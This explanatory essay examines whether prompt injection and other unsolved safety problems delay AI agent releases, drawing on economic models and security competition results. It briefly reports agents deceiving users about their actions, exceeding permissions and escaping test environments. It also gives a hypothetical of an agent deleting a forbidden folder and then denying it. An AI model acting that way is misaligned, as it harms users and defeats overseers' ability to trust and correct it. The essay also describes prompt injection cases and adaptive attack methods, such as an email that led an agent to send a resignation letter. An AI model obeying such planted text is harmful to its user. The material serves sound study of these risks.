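# Do unsolved safety problems delay the commercial release of AI agents?

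## What would count as a safety problem delaying an AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that uses tools to take actions with limited supervision, such as clicking links, sending messages, buying things or running code. Most well-known agents were released to the public or gained their main abilities in 2024 and 2025. At least one large developer has said that it does not expect ever to completely remove its agents' vulnerability to prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in content the agent reads make it act against its user's wishes.

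A weakness like this could plausibly delay a product's launch, but whether it does is hard to establish, mostly because the date that would settle any particular case is usually secret. A simpler problem to resolve first is that people use "safety problem" and "release" to mean several different things.

### Acting instead of answering

An agent may run on the same model that answers questions in a chat window. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an agent in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. How much equipment makes a model an agent is partly a matter of judgment. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent agents, requires a system to work with little oversight, break a broad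 goal into steps (in practice, reliably make at least three tool calls on its own), handle vague instructions, and be able to change something outside the conversation.

An agent's ability to change things outside the conversation matters most for safety. Staufer and colleagues point out that a chatbot often causes harm through a person who acts on what it wrote, whereas an agent can cause harm directly.

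An agent's mistakes can do more harm when it has access to a user's logged-in accounts. The agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser from OpenAI, clicks and types inside the user's own browser, where she may already be logged in to her mail, her bank and her employer's files. Websites where she is logged in will treat the agent's clicks as hers. She can ignore a chatbot's bad advice about a payment, but an agent can make the payment itself.

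OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which a user asks an agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The user's inbox contains an email from a stranger that instructs the agent to write to the chief executive and resign on the user's behalf. OpenAI staged the attack using an automated attacker it had trained to find such vulnerabilities. The agent mistook the planted text for a genuine instruction, sent the resignation letter, and never wrote the out-of-office reply.

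(Note that nobody broke into anything. The attacker needed her email address and no password, because the agent was already inside.)

### Outsiders, users and the agent itself

The same inbox agent could also cause harm through misuse or misalignment. In misuse, the user intends harm and the agent does what she asks, such as sending a thousand people a fake invoice. In misalignment, the agent pursues ends or uses means that its developer and user did not intend, without any outside attacker. For example, an agent told to tidy the inbox might delete a folder it had no permission to touch and then report that it deleted nothing.

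Developers draw these distinctions slightly differently. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the published safety report on an early web-browsing agent, groups risks by whether the user, the model or the website is "misaligned". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper about artificial general intelligence (AGI), groups them by who the adversary is, and reserves "misalignment" for an AI that takes actions it knows its developer did not intend. It classes harm that the AI causes without realizing it as a mistake, and argues that ordinary testing should work well for mistakes.

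OpenAI ran Operator without its safeguards on 100 everyday tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance, including an email sent to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. OpenAI's safety report classes these errors as model misalignment, but in DeepMind's scheme they look like plain mistakes. If a launch slipped by a month because an agent kept making such errors, it would be a safety delay in OpenAI's terms, while another person would say the product wasn't finished.

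*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that real cases also mix the categories. Keeping them separate is still useful because evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another. NIST, for instance, asked the industry about hijacked and misaligned agents but explicitly excluded people's use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. The commercial pressure on a company probably differs too, since prompt injection mostly hurts its customers, who may complain or leave, while misuse mostly hurts people who aren't its customers.

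The best-known delays of autumn 2026 show how easily different kinds of safety problems can be confused. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, held back some models because its misuse classifiers (filters that catch harmful requests) were not good enough, which is a misuse problem. OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra for misalignment, because it deceived users about its actions and exceeded its permissions. Neither company gave prompt injection as its reason, so these cases don't show that prompt injection delays agents.

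### Unsolved and unpatched

Most software flaws are ordinary bugs, such as memory errors, that an engineer can fix by changing a few lines of code once someone notices them. Agents have plenty of these bugs, and one may well delay a launch by a week, but that would tell us little about whether unsolved safety problems delay releases.

An *unsolved problem* is a known weakness that no available fix removes without also removing much of the product's usefulness. One example is prompt injection, the weakness behind the resignation letter. OpenAI trained an updated model against the attacks its testing found and sent that model to every Atlas user. But this training works only on particular attacks, or families of attacks, and attackers can write different emails. OpenAI wrote in the same post that prompt injection as a whole is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *OpenAI says prompt injections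 that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) quotes outside experts who called the risk "a feature not a bug".

An agent that never reads anything written by strangers is completely safe from their instructions, but it also can't answer email, compare hotels or do most of what people want an agent for. Milder versions of this tradeoff are already available. Atlas, for example, has a logged-out mode, in which the agent starts work without access to the user's accounts. This removes much of what an attacker could steal, but it also prevents the agent from doing any task that needs an account.

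Waiting for a patch delays a release for a limited time, but prompt injection may never be solved, so a company that insisted on waiting for a solution would in effect be canceling its agent. A company that postpones a release over an unsolved problem must therefore be waiting for something less than a solution. Usually this will be a better test result, such as a lower *attack success rate*, the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants. Where no law sets the required rate, the company must judge how low is low enough.

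### Which release, and which response

A product has more than one release date. A typical agent could pass through these steps, though vendors use the labels loosely and often skip some:

1. *Internal use.* Employees run the agent on real work. Outsiders can already get hurt at this point; in the summer of 2026 models from several companies escaped their internal test environments, and some hacked into other people's systems.
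2. *Research preview.* A limited group gets early access to something the vendor labels experimental. OpenAI released Operator this way, saying that it wanted to watch real use closely before a broader release.
3. *Beta.* Many more people can try it, and the vendor still calls it unfinished.
4. *General availability.* All customers of a paid or free plan get it as a finished product.
5. *Action without approval.* The agent completes the purchase or sends the email without stopping to ask.

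Companies rarely hold a launch event when an agent becomes able to act without approval. They may add this ability as a setting or allow it for some tasks before others, and a product in preview may have it while a finished one does not. Staufer and colleagues use a five-level scale on which the user's role shrinks from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. The online edition of the AI Agent Index places chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. A safety weakness might delay unattended action by two years without changing the beta's release date, so it would be true but incomplete to say that the agent launched on schedule.

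At each of these steps, a company that knows of a weakness can postpone the release, restrict it, ship with a warning, or ship unchanged and say nothing. Restricting means releasing on time but with fewer users, fewer permitted actions or more required approvals. Shipping with or without a warning means accepting the risk, but a warning gives the customer a chance to refuse it.

OpenAI restricted Operator in most of the ways available. It limited the preview group, trained the agent to refuse banking transactions, made it ask before sending email or completing a purchase, and paused it on sensitive sites whenever the user looked away. Such restrictions sometimes fail. Across 607 test tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in about 92% of the cases that called for it, and it refused the forbidden high-risk tasks about 94% of the time. Warnings are less of a burden on a vendor. OpenAI's *Understanding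 prompt injections* (2025) describes, under the heading "Let users decide", how the company tells people what data a connected app may expose and what could go wrong.

Restricting an agent is harder to distinguish from postponing it than it seems. To a customer who wanted an agent to do her banking, Operator with banking switched off is an agent that hasn't been released yet. It is therefore sensible to specify the feature and the release step before asking whether there was a delay.

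### The date nobody sees

A *postponement* is a release that happens later than it would have happened without the safety problem. The length of the delay is therefore one date minus another:

delay = actual release date − release date had there been no safety problem

The actual release date is public, but the date the agent would have been released without the safety problem can't be observed. The closest substitute is the date the company planned before it found the problem, and companies mostly keep such plans private. If a vendor plans to release an agent in March, finds it too easy to hijack, and announces it in June, outsiders see a June launch and no delay.

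GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare case in which a planned release date was reported. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that OpenAI had been aiming for an October debut inside ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. Even with that date and an interview with the head of safety systems, it is unclear how to classify the case. Zeff reports that OpenAI scrapped the release and turned to the safety of later models, while Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls it a delay. If the release was scrapped, the length of the delay can't be calculated because there is no actual release date to compare with the planned one.

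More often, the company itself discloses the delay afterwards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. He has also said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months, as Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility*. There is no particular reason to doubt him, but he told both stories to show that his company is careful, and delays that don't make a company look careful go unreported.

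Even when a company announces a delay, it can be unclear what is delayed. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced a six-week delay, which CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) presents as a delay of a model's release. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, the six weeks apply to pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, and the halt on some releases over misuse classifiers is separate. The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also refers to training. A six-week delay in training may not delay the launch by the same amount, since the company might make up the time in testing or lose more. Either way, the delay is to a new model, and agents that run on last year's model continue as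 before.

### Stated reasons and real ones

Suppose the delay is public and its length is known. The company says "safety". Should one believe it?

Any delay could have a cause other than safety, such as an agent that is too clumsy or costs too much to run, or a lack of computing capacity to serve everyone who would sign up. Safety is a more flattering reason to give than any of these, and it may not be an expensive one. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the November announcement, though one morning's trading in a newly listed stock is thin evidence about why anybody bought. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined Anthropic because they knew it for some responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond in a similar way.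 He argues from this that the market can reward good conduct, but if he is right, it also rewards the appearance of good conduct.

Companies can be just as tempted to hide a safety delay. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a review by NIST staff of the replies to their notice, reports wide agreement that security worries are a barrier to adopting agents. A vendor who announces that its launch must wait because strangers could hijack its agent adds to that worry and may give attackers ideas. It is easier to say that the product needs more polish. So some delays that companies attribute to safety have other causes, and some real safety delays are attributed to something else. Nobody knows which group is bigger, and it would be wishful to assume that they cancel out.

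Sometimes even the company cannot cleanly say whether a delay was caused by a safety problem. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describing the trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra as a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness". An agent that gives up at the first obstacle is a poor product, but one that never gives up will eventually get around an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose. If engineers spend three months adjusting that balance, they are working on quality and safety at once, and the company cannot divide that time between the two.

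For the rest, some kinds of evidence would help a good deal more than a press statement:

- A dated plan from before anyone found the problem, such as a roadmap, a customer contract or a document that comes out in court.
- A bar that the company set in advance, with a test result below it at the planned date and one above it at launch. If the agent finally ships with the same scores it had when the company held it back, something else was probably the cause.
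- The pattern of what slipped. A shortage of computing capacity should slow a company's other heavy products too. Prompt injection should hold back the agent, or only its logged-in mode, while the plain chatbot built on the same model goes out on time.
- The shape of the restrictions. A ban on banking but not on groceries looks like worry about harm, whereas a cap on tasks per day looks more like a shortage of machines.
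- Testimony from people who argued for waiting and lost. For weaknesses that a company knew about and shipped in silence, there may be no other evidence at all.

Catalogues of launched products cannot show on their own how many agents a safety problem has stopped, or how long it delayed others. Staufer and colleagues left out internal products and limited pre-releases, which was reasonable because they wanted agents that the public could use. But such a list omits any agent that a company is still holding back, and an agent released after a year's delay looks the same in it as one released without delay. A list that includes agents on sale with prompt injection unsolved does prove that this weakness doesn't stop every release.

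## Economic models of when to release a product with a known flaw

Companies that sell agents despite prompt injection must have decided that waiting was not worth it. Economists and computer scientists have modelled this kind of decision for more than twenty years, mostly for bugs in ordinary software. Their models give an idea of what a company that cares mainly about profit would do, and which facts would change its decision, but they can't reveal any particular company's launch plan.

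### Who pays when the product fails

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson blamed insecure products on bad incentives at least as much as on bad engineering. He began with fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint about a withdrawal had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so banks there grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security and still had much less fraud.

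Anderson argued that trouble is likely when the party who could protect a system is not the one who suffers when it fails. He wrote that people might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own computer, but hardly $1 to stop criminals from using that computer to attack Amazon. Agents can create the same problem. If a hijacked agent sends fake invoices to everyone in its user's address book, most of the victims have no contract with its vendor.

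Anderson added that companies gain an advantage by entering software markets early. A program often becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first copy costs far more to make than the next million, and customers who have built their work around a product find it expensive to leave (economists call this lock-in). Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm. He therefore thought that the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" was often perfectly rational. It is less clear how strongly this applies to agents. Trying a second AI browser takes a few minutes, though moving a company's workflows and connected accounts to another vendor would take much longer.

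Buyers could reward a vendor for waiting only if they could tell a secure product from an insecure one. In an example Anderson borrowed from the economist George Akerlof, a market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer $2,000, so the owners of good cars refuse to sell, and the price falls to $1,000. A vendor that spends three months making its agent harder to hijack is in the same position as the owner of a good car. Independent testing might help, but Anderson warned that vendors who choose and pay their own evaluators will look for the most lenient one.

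### Selling first and fixing later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a software company that chooses when to release a product and how much to invest in repairing it afterwards. Its main assumption is that repairs are a fixed cost. A carmaker pays to repair each car it recalls, whereas a software company writes a patch once and distributes copies for almost nothing. A patch that costs $1 million to write costs $10 per customer if the product has 100,000 customers, and one cent if it has 100 million.

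In the model, a vendor in a larger market has more reason to release early, with more bugs, and patch later. Investment in patching and early entry also reinforce each other, since a company that is good at repairs can launch sooner. With two competing vendors, the one whose product offers customers more value enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at release, but customers gain from getting it sooner and from better support.

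In both the 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* and the earlier one, a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. The model therefore does not support the claim that software companies always ship too early. The monopolist probably waits too long because a seller collects only part of what customers gain from having the product sooner, so it undervalues speed. If bugs also harm people outside the sale, the best release date for society is later, so whether a company ships too early or too late depends on how large that harm is.

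Vendors can deliver patches more easily for agents than they could for software in 2006, because they can update a hosted model without asking anyone to install anything. But they have only a partial patch for prompt injection.

### What a month's delay costs

A simple condition captures much of this. Suppose a vendor has a finished agent with a known flaw and must choose between launching today and launching in a month. Let

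- *m* be the profit the agent would earn in that month,
- *c* be what the vendor loses to rivals by arriving a month later,
- *h* be the expected harm from the flaw during a month on the market, counting everybody who suffers it,
- *s* be the share of that harm that the vendor ends up bearing, through refunds, lawsuits, lost customers and so on.

Assume also that engineers improve the agent just as fast after launch as before it. Then from the second month onward the agent is equally safe on either plan, and the two plans differ only in the first month's profit and harm and in the ground lost to rivals. Launching today earns *m*, avoids losing *c*, and costs the vendor *s·h*. So a month's delay pays the vendor only when

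s·h > m + c

Here is an example with invented numbers, in millions of dollars. Let m = 10, c = 5 and h = 40. A vendor that bears a quarter of the harm expects to pay 10 for launching now and 15 for waiting, so it launches. A vendor that bears half expects to pay 20 for launching, so it waits. The flaw is the same in both cases. (The switch comes at s = 0.375, which is why liability rules that move losses onto vendors could change release dates without making anybody a better engineer.)

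Society as a whole should count all of the harm, and also what users gain from the agent beyond what they pay for it. Suppose users gain 20 a month. The loss to rivals mostly drops out, because what this vendor loses another vendor picks up. A month's delay then spares people 40 in harm and costs them 30 in profit and user benefit, so society would prefer to wait, including in the case where the vendor launches. With a larger user benefit the disagreement can run the other way:

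| Vendor's share of harm | Monthly benefit to users | Vendor's choice | Better for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 | launch (10 < 15) | wait (40 > 30) |
| 0.5 | 20 | wait (20 > 15) | wait (40 > 30) |
| 0.5 | 35 | wait (20 > 15) | launch (40 < 45) |

In the bottom row the vendor is too cautious, as the monopolist is in *Sell First, Fix Later*.

The condition also gives the length of the delay. The vendor launches once *h* has fallen to (m + c)/s, which is 30 for the vendor bearing half the harm. If its engineers remove a tenth of the remaining expected harm each month, *h* falls from 40 to 36, then 32.4, then 29.2, so the agent launches after three months with almost three quarters of the original expected harm remaining. Getting *h* below 1 would take about three years at that pace. A profit-seeking company can therefore delay a launch because of an unsolved problem and still launch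 long before anyone solves it.

Vendors can often do better by launching a restricted agent than by waiting. Suppose that switching off banking halves the harm to 20 and cuts the month's profit only from 10 to 9. For the vendor that bears half the harm, launching would now cost 10 and waiting 14, so it launches the restricted agent. Restrictions should therefore be more common than postponements where a few features cause most of the danger.

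Waiting makes sense only while the harm is still falling. If the harm stops falling at 35, this vendor can't reach 30 by waiting and has to cancel the agent, restrict it or find another way to reduce its losses.

Anderson gave a reason to expect stalls even with ordinary bugs. In his example, a product has a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender with 10 million hours will find about 10,000, so the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only 1%. (Anderson's text gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, ten times too high on his own figures, but his point still holds.) He acknowledged that a single fix might sometimes remove a whole class of bugs, as a new compiler might for one common type of memory error.

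### What only real use can teach

The condition assumed that repairs go equally fast before and after launch, which software companies have some reason to doubt. Testers often can't reproduce the errors that customers run into, because those errors come from odd interactions between the product and the customer's machine. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, cite a 2002 memo in which Microsoft's chief executive credited automatic error reports with helping to eliminate more than half of all errors in Office XP.

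If a month of real use teaches the vendor something worth *l*, delaying is worthwhile only when s·h > m + c + l. The cautious vendor above, which faces $20 million in harm and $15 million in delay costs, would launch rather than wait if it expected the lessons to be worth more than $5 million. OpenAI gave roughly this reason for releasing Operator as a preview.

August and Niculescu, however, found cases in which a vendor should release later when its users report more bugs. In their model, the vendor looks for bugs until release and its users take over afterwards, so discovery speeds up as the user base grows. One possible reason for the later release is that a vendor whose users find bugs quickly needs less time on the market to deal with them.

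Whether society should hurry in order to learn is a separate question. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers a regulator who has two periods and doesn't know whether AI is harmful. Adoption brings a benefit *b* per period. With probability *p* it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The regulator learns about damage only if people actually use AI, and full adoption in the first period reveals the truth. If the news is bad, the regulator stops. Full adoption is then worth

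(b − p·d) + δ·(1 − p)·b

where δ is the weight on the second period. Take b = 1, d = 3, p = 0.4 and δ = 0.9 (invented again). The first period loses 0.2 on average, but the chance to carry on if AI turns out to be harmless is worth 0.54, so the regulator should go ahead despite expecting a loss at first. In general this holds while *p* is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), here about 0.49, compared with 0.33 for a regulator who cannot learn. (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in that denominator, but the payoff above gives a plus.)

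The argument weakens if adoption cannot be reversed. A regulator who expects AI to do more good than harm should then move more slowly than if there were nothing to learn, although a pessimistic regulator may still want a little adoption to learn more. The argument no longer holds if researchers can discover the harm in a laboratory, because adopting early then teaches them nothing extra. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. Gans attributes the disagreement to their assumption that society learns over time whether or not anybody adopts the technology.

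Laboratory testing works fairly well for discovering prompt injection weaknesses. OpenAI's automated attacker found the resignation-letter attack without any customer falling victim to it. But laboratory tests can't easily measure how often criminals will attack, which attacks they will choose and how much they will steal. They can establish the flaw but not *h*, so a vendor could legitimately need some real use to estimate *h*.

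But the need for some real use supports a small launch. In Gans's model, when adoption is reversible, the regulator should choose full adoption or none, because the chance of spotting harm rises in proportion to use. If instead the first few thousand users of an agent reveal most of the surprises, a limited preview provides most of the learning with a fraction of the harm. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) derive a somewhat similar rule for a regulator who doesn't know what a developer will learn. The regulator leaves development untaxed up to a hard quota, much like a regulatory sandbox, which is a supervised trial of limited size.

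A lab can also give a preview to defenders first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a lab that chooses how long defenders have a model before attackers can use it, weighing the defenders' gain against the cost of a later release. A head start helps when defenders can use the time to repair their systems. It would help much less against prompt injection, because customers who get early access can't repair the agent.

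### Reputation and lasting harm

The vendor's share of the harm is hard to estimate and may exceed one. If a hijacking is widely reported, the company could lose more than the victims did, because customers may lose trust in all of its products. A large company with other businesses to protect might therefore delay an agent that a startup would ship. But an attack only damages the vendor's reputation if customers notice it and know whom to blame, and a user whose agent forwards a confidential email to a stranger may never find out.

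August and Niculescu assume that a vendor loses goodwill at a rate proportional to the number of remaining bugs times the number of users. A vendor therefore loses little goodwill from a flaw while it has few users and much more once it has many, which again favours starting with a small launch. This assumption may understate the loss for agents, because a single spectacular failure in a preview could be widely reported.

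A larger share of the losses doesn't guarantee a later release either. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) compares ordinary software, which customers run themselves, with software that the vendor hosts, as agent vendors typically host their models. A hosting vendor bears a larger proportion of the costs of defects, but in the paper's model it releases earlier, with more defects, and patches a smaller proportion of them. This is consistent with the condition above, which changes only *s*, because a move to hosting also changes the vendor's profits and repair decisions. A company's liability alone is therefore not enough to predict how long it will delay a release.

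The vendor of a hosted agent can switch it off quickly, so its adoption is fairly reversible in Gans's terms, but switching it off does not undo harm such as a leaked document or a stolen payment. Because *h* in the condition is an average, it can also be the same for a thousand small refunds as for a slight chance of a disaster. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to consider any harm from a disaster beyond the value of its assets.

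### Buyers who hold back

A vendor can launch on schedule and still find that customers leave the agent switched off. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a company that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. More capable AI is more productive. Where the company's access controls are weak, it also gets more access and authority, so a break-in does more damage. Solving Choi's profit equation for the best security budget, and then for the best scope of deployment, gives

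scope = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

where θ is the AI's capability, λ the severity of a breach and μ the company's readiness to use AI well. (This holds when λθ is above 1 and the resulting scope is positive.) With λ = 9 and μ = 20, which are again invented, a rise in capability from 1 to 4 *reduces* the best scope from 16 to 13. The scope bottoms out at 12 when capability reaches 9, and grows from there.

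Choi calls this a deployment paradox and says it applies only where greater capability brings greater access. A company can avoid it by limiting each agent to the data and permissions its task requires. Cautious buyers reduce *m*, which makes delay cheaper for the vendor. Customers' worries can therefore delay an agent's release even if no court ever makes the vendor pay for a break-in.

Buyers also wait for reasons unrelated to safety. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company that risks being stuck with an obsolete system if it fully deploys AI today. In this model, faster progress can delay full deployment while making a small pilot more attractive. It is therefore hard to tell from outside whether a company is spending a year on a pilot because it fears hijacking or because it is waiting for a better model.

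### Racing against rivals

So far *c* has been fixed, but it depends on what competitors do. A vendor loses little by waiting if they all wait too. Otherwise, its customers may pick a rival's agent that is just as easy to hijack, and then the delay costs the vendor money and prevents hardly any harm.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave an early model of such a race, with the first very powerful AI in mind. Each of *n* teams has a capability somewhere between 0 and *K*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have some enmity *e*, which is 0 if they don't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When nobody knows anyone's capability,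 including their own, each team settles on a safety level of

K / (e·n)

or on 1 if that number is larger. With K = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. Halving the enmity brings the two-team risk down to zero.

If the two teams at full enmity can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. A leader with a large enough advantage can take full precautions and still stay ahead.

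The AI browser market differs greatly from this model, because a company can survive coming second and a hijacked inbox doesn't end the contest for everyone. Still, the prediction that crowded, close races lead to fewer precautions doesn't seem to depend on apocalyptic stakes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a newer model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting the industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

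Firms that can observe and respond to each other over time may do better. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at its own steady pace. If the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both race when this risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be an equilibrium, so each firm does roughly what it expects the other to do.

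In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a lead before its rival responds. The two models disagree about the effect of information largely because Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose only once, while Fudenberg and Koh let firms react to each other. Companies that release one agent after another, and can see each other's releases, look more like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

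For prompt injection, however, the firms' shared risk is probably small. One vendor's hijacked agent may frighten another's customers, but it doesn't put both out of business, so Fudenberg and Koh's model would predict racing. Their model allows for more restraint over dangers that could bring down the whole industry. This would fit the delays of autumn 2026, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI blamed on prompt injection, but two companies are too few to test the model.

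*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose unsafe development. The preregistered comparison between higher and lower levels of risk did not come out as predicted. Companies may behave differently from experimental participants, but if they behave similarly, voluntary delays should come mostly from companies that are comfortably ahead.

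## Security tests: why prompt injection counts as unsolved

Delaying an agent's release benefits a vendor only while its engineers are making the agent safer. Since 2025, engineers have made the best models much harder to hijack with hidden instructions, but attackers who adapt their methods still succeed. The most reliable defences remove some of the agent's abilities.

### Why there is no simple fix

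SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, has a dependable fix. Many websites build a command in the database language SQL by combining fixed text with whatever a visitor types into a form. If the visitor types a piece of SQL instead of a name, a carelessly written site runs it, and the visitor may be able to read or change the whole database. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never runs that text as a command.

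A language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. The developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it predicts the next token from all of them together. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may therefore never fully mitigate prompt injection. They can train a model to prefer its user's instructions, or mark outside text as data. Both make the model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions, but neither creates a firm boundary.

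David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that outsiders trick into using its privileges for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He advises that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, its use case may be a poor one for a language model.

This argument rules out a guarantee of security, but we need tests to find out how often attacks succeed. That rate matters because few vendors would delay a release over a model that followed one planted instruction in a billion. Companies already let human assistants read email, even though people have no firm boundary between instructions and data either.

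### Two public competitions

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute ran a public competition to make AI agents break their rules. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. More than 60,000 succeeded, and every model broke every kind of rule at least once. Attacks typed into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for attacks hidden in outside content. When the organisers replayed a selection of the best attacks, a single try produced violations in 20% to 60% of the settings, depending on the model, and ten tries produced violations in nearly all settings for most models.

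A second competition, in late 2025, dealt only with hidden instructions and set a harder task. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 settings in which participants planted text in content such as emails, files or web pages. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specific harmful action and, in most settings, also gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. In one setting, the agent had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

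The drop from 27.1% to these figures isn't evidence of progress, because the second competition required more of participants and counted attempts instead of sessions. Judging by the spread between models, a vendor's training matters a great deal, and it mattered more than the model's general capability. Still, participants broke even Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 settings that counted toward the results. The attacks that beat it also worked on every other model, between 44% and 81% of the time, and one template, with small changes, worked in 21 settings and on nine models. So the weakness is common to the whole industry, and a vendor that postpones its agent is waiting for a fix that no rival has either.

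Gray Swan has continued the competition, with rounds through August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). When researchers replay attacks from the competition, fewer than 1% now succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

### Attackers who adapt

Replaying a known attack is a weak test, because a real attacker who fails will try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against users who try to get forbidden answers. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The success rate rose from 2% to 96% against one training method, and from as little as 1% to above 95% against two methods that rely on careful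 prompt wording. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers collectively succeeded in every case.

These attackers had a lot of computing power, and when they attacked a filter, they could see its confidence score. Someone attacking a commercial agent usually sees much less. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) told their automated attacker only whether each attempt had worked, and gave it six rounds to improve. One filter, PIGuard, blocked every fixed attack on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adapted attacks got through. Nasr and colleagues had reached a 71% success rate against the same filter in a different set-up.

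The best models of 2026 are much tougher, but so are the attackers. At Google DeepMind, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, set 16 cooperating AI agents to attack a model in each of 100 simulated tasks, sharing notes on what nearly worked. They had to make the model take an unrelated action, such as logging a blood pressure reading while it was booking a tutor. The share of tasks in which the model resisted every attempt depended heavily on who attacked and for how long:

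| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |

Google's strongest model looks perfectly safe in the first column but fails in a third of the tasks in the last. A company that holds back its agent until the attack success rate falls below a threshold must therefore also specify the attacker and how many tries it gets. The agent will probably pass eventually if the test stays the same, but if the company updates the attacker with each generation of models, the agent may have to improve just to keep the same score.

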